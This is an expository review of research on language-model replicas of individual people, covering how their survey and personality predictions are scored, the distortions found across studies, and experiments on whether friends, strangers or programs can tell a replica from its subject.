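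Both scores depend on how long the researchers wait before asking again. Park and colleagues waited two weeks. On 108 of 131 survey questions, their participants were more consistent than earlier panels re-interviewed at two-year intervals. The same replica would get a higher normalised accuracy if it were tested against a two-year retest.

A replica can score above the subject's own retest, so the retest isn't really a ceiling. Take the subject from the lunch example, who accepts 75% of invitations. If somebody repeats an invitation, the two answers will agree with a probability of $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$. A replica with exactly the subject's policy will also match the subject 62.5% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 100%. But a less faithful model that always predicts yes will match 75% of the time and score 120%, because it doesn't reproduce the subject's variability.

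The same holds for correlations. Write a person's deviation on two occasions as $d_1 = s + e_1$ and $d_2 = s + e_2$, where $s$ is the stable part and the $e$ terms are independent noise. If $\rho$ is the stable share of the variance, then

$$\mathrm{Corr}(d_1, d_2) = \rho, \qquad \mathrm{Corr}(s, d_2) = \sqrt{\rho}$$

A subject's earlier answer is a noisy predictor of their later one, so a replica that reproduced $s$ exactly would predict the later answer better than the earlier answer does. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) applies this rule to survey predictions and takes the square root of the data's reliability as the correlation that a noise-free prediction should reach.

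### What replicas recover of a person's deviations

Ahn and colleagues measured individual fidelity directly by removing the item means before comparing anything. If $z_{pi}$ is person $p$'s answer to question $i$ on a scale from 0 to 100, $\hat z_{pi}$ the replica's answer and $\bar z_i$ the item mean, they compute

$$d_{pi} = z_{pi} - \bar z_i, \qquad \hat d_{pi} = \hat z_{pi} - \bar z_i, \qquad R^2 = \mathrm{Corr}(d_{pi}, \hat d_{pi})^2$$

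over all pairs of people and questions. A model that gives everyone the item mean gets no credit, because its deviations are all zero.

They applied this to four public datasets: Twin-2K-500, the 19 later studies that Peng and colleagues ran with people from the same pool, a survey from the 2016 US election, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. They scored replicas that other researchers had designed, so the results don't reflect a weak design of their own.

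| Dataset | Replicas' accuracy | Item-mean baseline | Variance in deviations that replicas explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| 2016 election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210 | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

The baseline beat the replicas in all four datasets, so an accuracy of 75% is no evidence that a replica captures anything about its subject. But the baseline has an advantage, because it averages other participants' answers to the same question, and nobody has those answers for an entirely new question. The results therefore don't mean that researchers should replace replicas with averages.

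The last column shows that the replicas capture a little about their subjects. To check that this wasn't chance, Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions of the replicas in Peng and colleagues' studies to other participants 10,000 times. The explained variance fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%, so the predictions fit their own subjects better than they fit other people. This small effect is concentrated in certain questions. In the election survey, the replicas explained about 20% of the variance in party identification and in ideology, but only 0.05% for patriotism.

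A figure such as 5% is hard to judge without knowing how much of the variance in people's deviations is predictable. To estimate this, Ahn and colleagues used questions in Twin-2K-500 that people answered again about four weeks later. They estimated that 61.2% of the variance was stable and 38.8% was noise. If the noise is unpredictable, the replicas' 5.28% is about 9% of the predictable variance.

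The stable part, 61.2 percentage points in all, has two components. Some people give higher answers than others to most questions, and this general tendency made up 6.4 points. The other 54.8 points were specific to particular questions, as when somebody is unusually keen on one policy and unusually hostile to another. The replicas recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the replicas never saw, recovered 58% of the question-specific part.

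It isn't clear whether the records lacked the missing information or the models failed to use it. Ahn and colleagues partly answer this with ridge regression, which uses a weighted sum of the facts in a record to predict a deviation, and keeps the weights small to avoid overfitting. It explained 9.00% of the variance in Peng and colleagues' studies and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.44% and 5.28% for the language models. The regression had an advantage because it had learned from other participants' answers to each question. Even so, its results show that the records contained more about these people than the replicas used. Since 15.35% is only a quarter of the stable variance, much of the rest probably wasn't in the records, or at least not in a form that a weighted sum can capture.

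Fine-tuning shows why the three levels need separate tests. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the untuned replicas' answers were too similar to one another, with a spread only 63% as wide as that of people's answers. Fine-tuning on the participants' earlier survey answers raised this to 93%. But the variance explained by the question-specific part of the replicas' answers fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points, and from 5.67 to 0.52 in Twin-2K-500. The item means also got worse. So the fine-tuned replicas differed from one another about as much as people do, but their differences matched those between their subjects less often than before fine-tuning.

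Fine-tuning can make a replica more accurate, but the gain may not extend far beyond the questions that the training covered. Park and colleagues raised accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% by fine-tuning a model on other participants' records, including their answers to the questions used in the test. In SocSci210, a fine-tuned model explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations for the studies in its training data, but 0.73% for new studies.

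### Are people too inconsistent to predict?

These low figures could be due to the subjects rather than the replicas, because people's answers can be unstable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examines a US survey that asked 3,712 people in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, and 41% changed their choice among the four options. The financial crisis came between the interviews, so some had presumably changed their minds. In another retest, in Berlin, the correlation was 0.54.

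*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human judgements that companies use to train language models, treats low consistency over time as a sign of a "non-attitude", where someone answers a question without having a settled view on it. If most answers were like this, a replica would have nothing to learn, and it would be sensible to predict the item mean.

Repeated answers can be used to estimate how much of a replica's error could come from noise in people's own answers. In Twin-2K-500, 38.8% of the variance was noise. The replicas explained about 5 of the remaining 61 percentage points, so most of what they missed was stable. The 61% estimate may be somewhat too high, because people could have remembered some of their answers from four weeks earlier. But even the risk question, with its correlation of 0.47 over two years, would have roughly 47% stable variance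 on the same assumptions, still far more than 5%.

The differences between kinds of question are stronger evidence. On the ten questions in Twin-2K-500 about support for particular policies, the replicas recovered 13.4 percentage points of variance through the question-specific part. On 29 questions about other things, they recovered 0.4. The stable question-specific part was nearly as large on those 29 questions (49.7%) as on the policy questions (55.7%), so inconsistency is probably not the main obstacle. A more plausible explanation is that the records included people's political views, which help to predict their support for a policy but not their answer to, say, a puzzle about probabilities.

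Park and colleagues' newer results fit this explanation. Their best replicas used a two-hour interview and the subject's answers to many other questions from the same survey. On questions with ordered options, the replicas' answers correlated with the subjects' at 0.64, while the subjects' answers correlated with their own retest answers at 0.76. These correlations estimate the relationship between underlying continuous attitudes, so they tend to be higher than ordinary ones and aren't directly comparable with the figures from Ahn and colleagues. Correcting for inconsistency in both the subjects' and the replicas' answers raises 0.64 to 0.74. The corrected figure estimates how well the stable parts of their answers agree, so the replicas would still get individual answers wrong more often than it suggests.

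Park and colleagues also ran a test that needs no correction, comparing each replica with a generic simulation, the same model with no information about anyone. For 200 participants, replicas built from demographics matched the generic simulation 75% of the time and their own subjects 61% of the time. Replicas built from interviews and surveys matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and their subjects 73% of the time. Replicas can therefore match individuals to a considerable degree, at least for attitudes that resemble what is already in the record.

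### A test on people far from the average

Another way to detect a model that relies on averages is to look at unusual people. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), using 125 Facebook users who had taken a personality test. Four language models read each user's posts and filled in, as that user, a 60-item questionnaire that measures the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers then compared the models' trait scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the users' real ones.

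GPT-4 had an average error of 0.50 on openness when it was given users' posts and answered one item at a time. Two much smaller models had an error of 0.47 without the posts. Both errors are below the 0.68 produced by drawing scores at random from a large earlier sample of the population, so beating random draws is weak evidence that GPT-4 learned something from the posts. Random draws are also an easy baseline to beat, because giving everyone the mean produces an error about 30% smaller if scores follow a bell curve.

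Di Cursi and colleagues then split the users by their real scores. GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. This is roughly what we'd expect of a model that rates nearly everyone as fairly open. GPT-4 did well overall because most of these users were fairly open, with a median score of 4.25 out of 5.

A model can make larger errors at the extremes even if it used the posts, because any sensible estimate from weak evidence is pulled towards the average. Comparing its answers with those produced without the posts is more informative, and the results were mixed. Having the posts reduced one model's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68 when it answered the whole questionnaire at once, but in several other cases they made little difference or increased the error. The study doesn't report correlations across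 users, on the grounds that scores with so little variation would make them misleadingly low. Correlations would still have been useful for showing whether the models at least ranked the 125 people correctly.

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the models each user's real trait scores instead of the posts, so the models only had to produce answers that fitted a known personality. GPT-4 did this well for extraversion and neuroticism, even for people with very high or low scores, but less consistently for the other traits. The three smaller models' answers still often drifted back towards the average, which missing information alone can't explain. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Di Cursi and colleagues expect that newer ones may do better.

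## How accurate replicas are and where they err

### Replicas built from two-hour interviews

Park and colleagues collected unusually detailed data on 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours, following a script about their lives and views on society and improvising follow-up questions. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and a Big Five personality test. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

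Claude Opus 5.5 then answered as each participant, using one of five records: demographic facts, a paragraph the participant had written about themselves, survey answers, the interview transcript, or the transcript and survey answers together. The prompt never included the survey answer the model had to predict, and for the personality test it left out every question about the same trait. The researchers also dropped 27 GSS questions that overlapped with the interview script, leaving 150.

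In this table, the GSS column shows how often an answer matched the participant's. The other two columns show average errors, so lower is better.

| Source of the answers | GSS accuracy | Personality error (scale 1 to 5) | Games error (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common or average answer | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Replica from demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Replica from self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
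| Replica from survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Replica from interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Replica from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The self-written paragraph helped about as little as demographics did. The interview and the survey answers each added about 10 points on the General Social Survey. Together they closed two thirds of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and matching the participants' own consistency. On personality, they closed about half of the equivalent gap.

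The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten GSS questions, even though nobody had asked those questions, and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. The replicas relied mostly on such facts rather than on how people talked, since bullet-point summaries of the interviews did almost as well as the transcripts (68.7%). With a random 80% of each transcript removed, the replicas still reached 67.1%.

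Richer records didn't improve predictions in the economic games, such as the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. No replica predicted people's choices much better than the sample average did, even though the participants were somewhat consistent. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may capture the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

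Toubia and colleagues, and later studies that build on their data, cite a different, often-quoted figure for this project, 85%. This is the interview replicas' normalised accuracy on the GSS in the 2024 version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. In the current version, the figure is 87% for replicas built from interviews and 92% for those built from interviews and survey answers, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%.

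### Eight distortions in a sample of replicas

Replicas can get many individual answers right and still give a misleading picture of the group. Park and colleagues looked for eight distortions that earlier researchers had found. The table's last column shows how much of the gap between demographic replicas and people closed when the model had the interview and survey answers.

| Distortion | Demographics | Interview and survey | People | Gap closed |
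|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answers are wrong (error in standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Answers vary too little (spread relative to people's) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Answers have the wrong distribution (distance in answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Answers to different questions correlate too strongly | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| A single dimension explains too much of the variance | 43% | 24% | 14% | 64% |
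| Attitudes follow ideology too closely (correlation) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Experimental effects are too large (multiple of the real effect) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Choices in games are too close to the most profitable ones | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The fourth, fifth and sixth rows describe replicas whose opinions are too consistent with one another. Real samples include many conservatives with some liberal views and liberals with some conservative ones. A replica of such a person tends to fill in missing opinions from the rest of the person's political camp, and so to get wrong the opinions on which that person differs from the camp.

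The inflated effects matter most to researchers who use replicas to plan experiments, because these researchers would recruit too few participants. In one experiment on willingness to harm dehumanised victims, the participants showed almost no effect (0.04 standard deviations), while the demographic replicas showed a significant one (0.23). The replicas with the fullest record showed no significant effect. Replicas were much better at ranking the five effects than at estimating their size, with a correlation of 0.92, though five studies is very few.

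The richer record reduced every distortion except the last. Fine-tuning a model on other participants' choices didn't remove that one either, and instead produced replicas that were too generous.

Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. The interviews aren't public. For independent tests, most researchers have studied a different set of people.

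### Twin-2K-500 and the 19 studies that followed

The 2,058 Americans in Twin-2K-500 each spent a total of about two and a half hours answering 500 questions in early 2025. More than half came from personality tests, and others covered cognitive ability, economic preferences and demographics. Toubia and colleagues held back 88 questions for testing. These came from classic experiments on biases in judgement and from a study in which people decided whether to buy each of 40 products.

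The replicas were 71.72% accurate, compared with 81.72% for the subjects' own retest. Their accuracy barely depended on how the researchers built them. The researchers tried a dozen combinations of model, format and instructions, including fine-tuning, and all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%. The replicas reproduced 6 of the 10 effects that people had shown in experiments comparing groups, and 2 of the 5 in experiments comparing each person's own answers.

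These experiments are famous, so a language model may have read about them in training. To get around this, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. The topics included hiring algorithms, fake news, privacy and luxury goods, and the researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance. They then put the same questions to GPT-4.1 with different amounts of information about each of the 1,784 people who took part:

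| Information about the subject | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, the model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

(The second correlation isn't zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

Replicas given the full record and those given only 14 demographic facts showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy. The full record improved the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still low. A correlation of that size explains about 4% of the variance, similar to the share Ahn and colleagues found in the same data and far less than the noise in people's answers would allow.

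The replicas did better on some questions than the average suggests. On one question, about feeling a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The replicas became much better at ranking people by how in control they felt, although their answers were hardly any closer to the real ones.

### Five ways in which replicas differ from their subjects

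Peng and colleagues sorted the errors into five distortions. The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that replicas are too similar to one another. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the replicas' answers varied less than people's. In an extreme case from Twin-2K-500, people were divided between a safer lottery and a riskier one with a bigger prize, but every replica chose the safer one.

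Peng and colleagues also point out that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the replicas' answers differed by 0.175 from those of the model with no record and by 0.252 from their own subjects' answers. This comparison is a bit unfair to the replicas, because people's answers contain noise that no model could match. On the Twin-2K-500 test questions, subjects' second answers differed from their first by about 0.18.

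The second distortion is stereotyping. The replicas' answers were closer still, at 0.132, to those of replicas that had only the 14 demographic facts. Peng and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical people who are demographically similar but rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that relies on demographics might rate both at 3.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) made 14,000 replicas of people in the European Social Survey from a profile of each person, including country and personal values, and compared answers to 15 questions about attitudes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the replicas' answers correlated at 0.59 with the typical answer for people with that profile, but at only 0.28 with the subject's own answer. With GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26.

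A short profile doesn't contain enough to predict an individual, but that explains only part of the replicas' error. People's real answers correlated at 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, so a replica that gave the typical answer would have scored 0.44. The models scored only 0.28 because their estimates of the typical answer were partly wrong. For example, they gave too much weight to facts in the profile that were close in meaning to the question. The profile also had too much influence overall, accounting for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the replicas' answers as in people's. When Suchecki and Florès removed the fact that a model relied on most, the next most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

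The third distortion is representation bias, meaning that replicas are more accurate for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate political views. The political difference may arise because replicas stay near the middle, where moderates are. A better record of each person may reduce the bias. In Park and colleagues' data, the accuracy gap between education groups was 6.9 points for replicas built from demographics, but 2.7 points for those built from interviews and survey answers. That is smaller than the 3.5-point gap between the groups in how consistent participants' own answers were.

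Replicas' answers also reflect opinions that come from the model, which Peng and colleagues call ideological bias. Compared with their subjects, the replicas were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, rated targeted advertising as less intrusive, and were more willing to pay taxes for other people's health care. In Twin-2K-500, about 45% of people supported more deportations, while 74% of replicas opposed them. Partisan bias may depend on the model and the questions, since Park and colleagues found almost none with Claude Opus 5.5. Across 92 GSS questions related to ideology, the replicas' average lean was no more than 0.03 standard deviations in either direction.

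The fifth distortion, hyper-rationality, means that replicas know more and reason better than the people they copy. Toubia and colleagues asked people how many African countries belong to the United Nations, after mentioning a high or low number. People's guesses moved towards that number, but 98.8% of the replicas gave the correct answer, 54. Another question concerned a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that kills 5%. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of replicas.

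*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) repeated these experiments with six other models. Gemma 4 reproduced the fewest effects, 5 of 16, and DeepSeek V4-Flash the most, 11. Both are recent models, so hyper-rationality doesn't simply go away as models improve.

Reproducing a human bias doesn't always make a replica accurate. People tend to stick with the default option. In Peng and colleagues' studies, replicas did this strongly in a well-known experiment on the bias, but not in a new version of it. They had probably learned the published result in training, which doesn't help predict what a particular person would do.

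### Why the studies seem to disagree

Compared with demographics alone, Park and colleagues' best replicas close 65% of the gap to people's own consistency on the GSS. Peng and colleagues didn't measure consistency in their new studies. If we borrow the figure from Twin-2K-500, though, their full record closes about 3%:

$$\frac{72.8 - 60.4}{79.5 - 60.4} = 65\%, \qquad \frac{74.8 - 74.6}{81.7 - 74.6} \approx 3\%$$

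Some of the confusion comes from studies using different scores, especially different kinds of correlation. According to Peng and colleagues, the 2024 version of Park's study computed correlations across questions for each participant, which gives a replica credit for knowing that some questions get higher answers than others. Peng and colleagues' own figure of 0.197 is a correlation across people for each question. Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds on the Twin-2K-500 tasks and found that correlations within a person's answers were medium to large, while most correlations across people were below 0.30.

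But studies disagree even when they use the same measure. *Synthetic Personalities* measured the same kind of correlation as Peng and colleagues and got up to 0.590, three times as high. Its replicas imitated 500 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. Their accuracy was 78.8% at best. In one comparison with the same model, the full record raised accuracy by 10.8 points over no record, whereas Peng and colleagues gained 1.4.

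This result also counts against the idea that Park and colleagues simply had a better model, because *Synthetic Personalities* used three open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their highest correlation, 0.232, from GPT-4.1. The model does matter somewhat. With the same interviews and surveys, an open Qwen model reached 69.0% on the GSS without fine-tuning, compared with 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 might also do better on Peng and colleagues' questions, but none of these studies tested it on them. Even the Qwen model closed nearly half of the gap between the score from always choosing the most common answer and the retest score.

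The main difference seems to be how much information the records contain about the questions. Both groups tested this with boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method that learns from other participants' answers to the same question. Given demographics and the rest of the survey, the trees reached 72.6% on Park and colleagues' GSS questions, almost exactly matching the best prompted replicas. On Peng and colleagues' outcomes, trees given the full record stayed below a correlation of 0.29 even after learning from 650 people, and the replicas did as well as trees trained on about 180. So a completely different method also extracted a lot of relevant information from Park and colleagues' records but little from Peng and colleagues'.

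This is because some records are more closely related to the test questions than others. In Park and colleagues' study, the survey part of the record consists of a person's answers to other questions from the same survey. If someone says they distrust Congress and the press, that is a good hint about their view of the Supreme Court. *Synthetic Personalities* picked its 183 test questions at random from the same pool as the record, so a test question about housing came with roughly 110 other housing questions. By contrast, Peng and colleagues used answers to personality tests and logic puzzles to predict, for example, whether someone would share a particular news article.

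Zhang and Ma found more direct evidence that relevance matters. When they predicted people's personality answers, the parts of the record most closely related to personality worked nearly as well as the whole record, and sometimes better. In *Synthetic Personalities*, accuracy grew with the number of questions in the record, and the gains were largest, at 8.6 points, on test questions where the model did badly without a record. Choosing the questions on which people differ most worked no better than choosing at random. The benefit of more questions is still consistent with relevance mattering, because a larger random selection is more likely to include something related to the test question.

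How the builder presents the record has a smaller effect. In *Synthetic Personalities*, using the original answers instead of a written summary added between 0.8 and 7.2 points, depending on the model. One woman's summary said only that she doesn't get annoyed when others take attention away from her, which left out that she had chosen the lowest of six options. Organising the answers might also help. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) sorted 100 people's Twin-2K-500 answers into background, ways of deciding, and preferences, which gave slightly better predictions than the raw answers.

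The type of question also matters. Park and colleagues' games show this most clearly, because the gain disappeared even though the people, interviews and model were the same as for the GSS questions. Many GSS questions ask about settled facts and opinions, such as someone's work or religion, that can come up in an interview. Choices in games also depend on the situation, as do many of Peng and colleagues' outcomes, which measured reactions to something participants had just seen. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations where one answer was more socially acceptable than another, where different participants saw different versions of a question, and where the topic was politics. Political opinions are among the easiest things to predict in other datasets, so the topic alone isn't a good guide to how well a replica will do.

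So replicas can be quite accurate when the record covers closely related matters, but even then the match may be looser than the scores suggest. Zhang and Ma tested whether each question relates to a personality trait in the same way in replicas as in people, which psychologists call metric invariance. No set of replicas met this standard on a 44-item personality test, even with the full record, and more than half of the questions related to their trait differently. A replica can therefore get somebody's openness score right with a different pattern of answers, and openness was one of the traits with the most discrepancies.

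Zhang and Ma found a similar split in people's free-text accounts of the pandemic. Replicas with a full record came closer to these accounts in content than replicas with only demographics, but mostly came no closer in style. People's accounts were more likely than the replicas' to run to several sentences and to name particular people and places, and they varied more in length.

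## Whether people can tell a replica from its subject

People who talk to a replica form an impression of who is talking from tone and timing as well as content, rather than comparing its answers with the subject's question by question. A replica might therefore fool the subject's friends despite mediocre survey scores, or be recognisable as a replica from its first message despite good ones.

### The judge's advantage

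Whether anyone can tell a replica from its subject depends on who is judging and what the test lets them do. Brunet therefore treats indistinguishability as a property of the replica, the judge and the test taken together. In the simplest test, a judge talks to both the subject and the replica and has to say which is the subject. The judge's advantage is

$$\text{advantage} = |2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1|$$

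It is 0 for a judge who is right half the time, 0.5 for one who is right 75% of the time, and 1 for one who is always right.

The formula takes the absolute value because a judge who is nearly always wrong must also be responding to some difference. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games. Their advantage was therefore 0.46, which means they could tell GPT-4.5 from the people it played against, even though they usually misidentified which was human.

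In other tests, the judge meets one partner at a time. If half the partners are real, and judges accept the real person as real with probability $h$ and the replica with probability $r$, their accuracy is $(h + 1 - r)/2$ and their advantage is $|h - r|$. Jones and Bergen expect this version to be easier for a machine to pass, because the judge must compare the machine with a mental picture of human behaviour rather than with a person in the same game.

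A longer test can make a slight difference easier to detect. Suppose a judge can pick the subject 55% of the time from a single exchange, an advantage of 0.1. If 100 exchanges provide equally good, independent clues, a judge who goes with the majority of the clues will be right about 84% of the time, an advantage of nearly 0.7.

Brunet points out that ten exchanges over six months and ten thousand in a week are different tests. Many exchanges tend to expose inconsistencies, while months of contact may reveal that nothing has happened to the replica in that time. How well the judge knows the subject also matters, because a stranger can notice that a reply sounds artificial but not that the subject would never have said it.

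### The Dennett experiment

In an early test, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, on subjects such as God and free will. For each question, they kept the model's first four answers that were long enough and didn't contain the words "Interviewer" or "Dennett". Then 25 experts on Dennett's work tried to pick out his answer from the five.

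The experts were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% that the researchers had predicted. Readers of a philosophy blog did almost as well (48%), while ordinary online participants got only 24%. With five options, the nearest equivalent to the judge's advantage is the share of the distance from guessing to perfection:

$$\frac{0.51 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20} = 39\%$$

This figure isn't directly comparable with an advantage measured with two options, because the model had four chances to produce a convincing answer. If we assume that experts choose whichever answer seems most like Dennett, and that their impressions vary along a bell curve, 51% accuracy with five options corresponds to about 77% with two, or an advantage of 0.54.

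The hardest question was whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. Eleven experts chose one of the replica's answers, that some existing robots already have them. Only five chose Dennett's own answer, in which he denied that today's smart machines have beliefs and recommended having a baby instead. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel defends the experts. For most of his career, Dennett held that a chess machine has beliefs if ascribing them to it is a good way to predict its moves, and he became more sceptical about AI only late in life. The experts' picture of Dennett came from much the same books the replica was trained on, so an answer typical of those books could seem more like Dennett than what he actually said.

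Schwitzgebel had already warned in the blog post *Results* (2022) that this was not a Turing test, in which a judge converses with the machine. He had "no doubt" that the experts would have found the model out in an extended conversation. Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel reported in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica* (2022) that it was fairly easy to expose their pilot models by asking the models about their own answers or about topics missing from the training data. This was a bigger weakness in 2022 than it is now, because GPT-3 could handle only about 1,500 words at a time. A follow-up question might also have led Dennett to add, as he later wished he had, that chess computers are agents of a very limited kind.

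Dennett told Vice (*In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*) that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good" and a few were nonsense. He "would sign on to" a few of the best without hesitation. This is some evidence that the model reproduced his views accurately, although he might also have signed on to the words of any philosopher who agreed with him.

### Friends and family as judges

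Strangers are now very poor at telling an AI from a human. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants worked with teammates by text and afterwards labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the human ones. People judging a replica of someone they know have more information to use.

For *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) recruited 114 people who knew at least one of 12 subjects. These judges chatted for three minutes with either the subject or a replica, then said which it was. The best replica was a small Llama model fine-tuned on the subject's messages, with a searchable memory of the subject's life. Judges accepted it as the real person in 44% of chats, 27 percentage points below the 71% for the real subjects. They accepted replicas made by prompting less often, in 25% of chats for Claude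 3.5 Sonnet and 5% for GPT-4o.

Wellyanto and colleagues had 20 of the subject's friends and colleagues, who had known him for 2 to 13 years, talk to him and his replica in the same chat for up to ten minutes. Thirteen of the 20 judges identified him correctly. In ten other rounds, the replica competed against a friend imitating the subject, and judges took the replica for the subject in seven. Neither result is clearly different from chance. In the first test, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. Even if all 20 had guessed, the measured advantage would have averaged about 0.18, because it is an absolute value and so counts scores below chance as well as those above it.

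| What the judges had to tell apart | Judges | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| AI and human teammates | Strangers | 0.04 |
| A friend and another friend imitating them (Wellyanto and colleagues) | Friends | 0.13 |
| Subject and fine-tuned replica with memory (Shi and colleagues) | Acquaintances | 0.26 |
| Subject and replica (Wellyanto and colleagues) | Friends | 0.30 |
| Subject and prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Shi and colleagues) | Acquaintances | 0.46 |
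| Subject and prompted GPT-4o (Shi and colleagues) | Acquaintances | 0.65 |

The second row comes from a humans-only study by Wellyanto and colleagues. In groups of three friends, one person talked normally, another imitated that person, and the third had to say who was who. The third friend was right in 17 of 30 rounds. So under the study's rules, people could barely tell two of their own friends apart, and a replica that fooled people equally often could still be very unlike its subject. The rules partly explain this result, because players had to discuss set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and anyone who asked unrelated personal questions forfeited the round's prize.

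The clearest evidence that the judge matters comes from *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which gave friends and strangers the same task. Both groups ranked the subject's real replies alongside those of five differently built replicas. The judges were seven people who had been his friends for at least three years and five strangers who had only a basic profile of him. The friends put the real reply first more often than any other. The strangers significantly preferred one of the replicas to the subject, like the judges who mistook GPT-4.5 for the human.

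Guo and colleagues studied only one subject and used a model with 7 billion parameters. The models in the other two studies are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so replicas built today may well be harder to detect.

### Programs as judges of style

Studies of writing style have tested newer models, usually using a program to judge the imitations. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles. They gave six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, samples of each reviewer's writing and asked for a new review in the same style. Their program measures the stylistic distance between two texts, which averages 0.20 for texts by the same person and 0.37 for texts by different people. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the sample was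 below 0.26.

Most of the models struggled to imitate the reviewers. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than the reviewers reused their own. This copying will raise scores on a test that only measures similarity, even though a replica that repeats its record reveals nothing new about the subject. For most models, the imitations also clustered away from the human texts, which suggests that each model kept its own writing habits. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), which covers more than 400 everyday authors, likewise concludes that models still struggle to imitate personal style.

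Chakrabarty and colleagues' greater success with famous authors doesn't contradict these results. They fine-tuned their models, whereas Gupta and Ishihara only prompted theirs, and they compared the models' writing with that of human imitators rather than the authors themselves.

### Do judges reward style over content?

A common objection to all these tests is that a replica can pass by getting the tone right while giving answers the subject wouldn't give. Dennett had a similar worry about the Turing test. He wrote that because Turing's challenge was to fool the judges, developers had added "cutesy humanoid touches" that disarm people.

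There is decent evidence for the objection. Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned model passed in 42% of chats without its memory of the subject's life and in 44% with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The model could have picked up some facts from the messages it trained on, however. In Wellyanto and colleagues' human study, players mostly said they had relied on word choice, typing habits, and how organised or sociable someone seemed, and rarely mentioned values or preferences. Five of the seven friends whom the replica fooled cited its style.

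The Dennett experiment suggests the opposite. Schwitzgebel thinks the model captured Dennett's content better than his style, since it lacked his wit. On a question about free will, 11 of the 25 experts rejected Dennett's joking reply and chose a bland statement of a position he was known to hold. They might have done better by paying more attention to style.

One reply to the objection is that judges can ask harder questions. In Shi and colleagues' study, judges consistently caught the replica when they asked about current events, such as the recent Super Bowl halftime show, or about where their partner was at that moment. Asking it directly whether it was an AI didn't work. However, the halftime question only reveals a lack of recent information, which a builder could fix by adding web search without making the replica any more like its subject.

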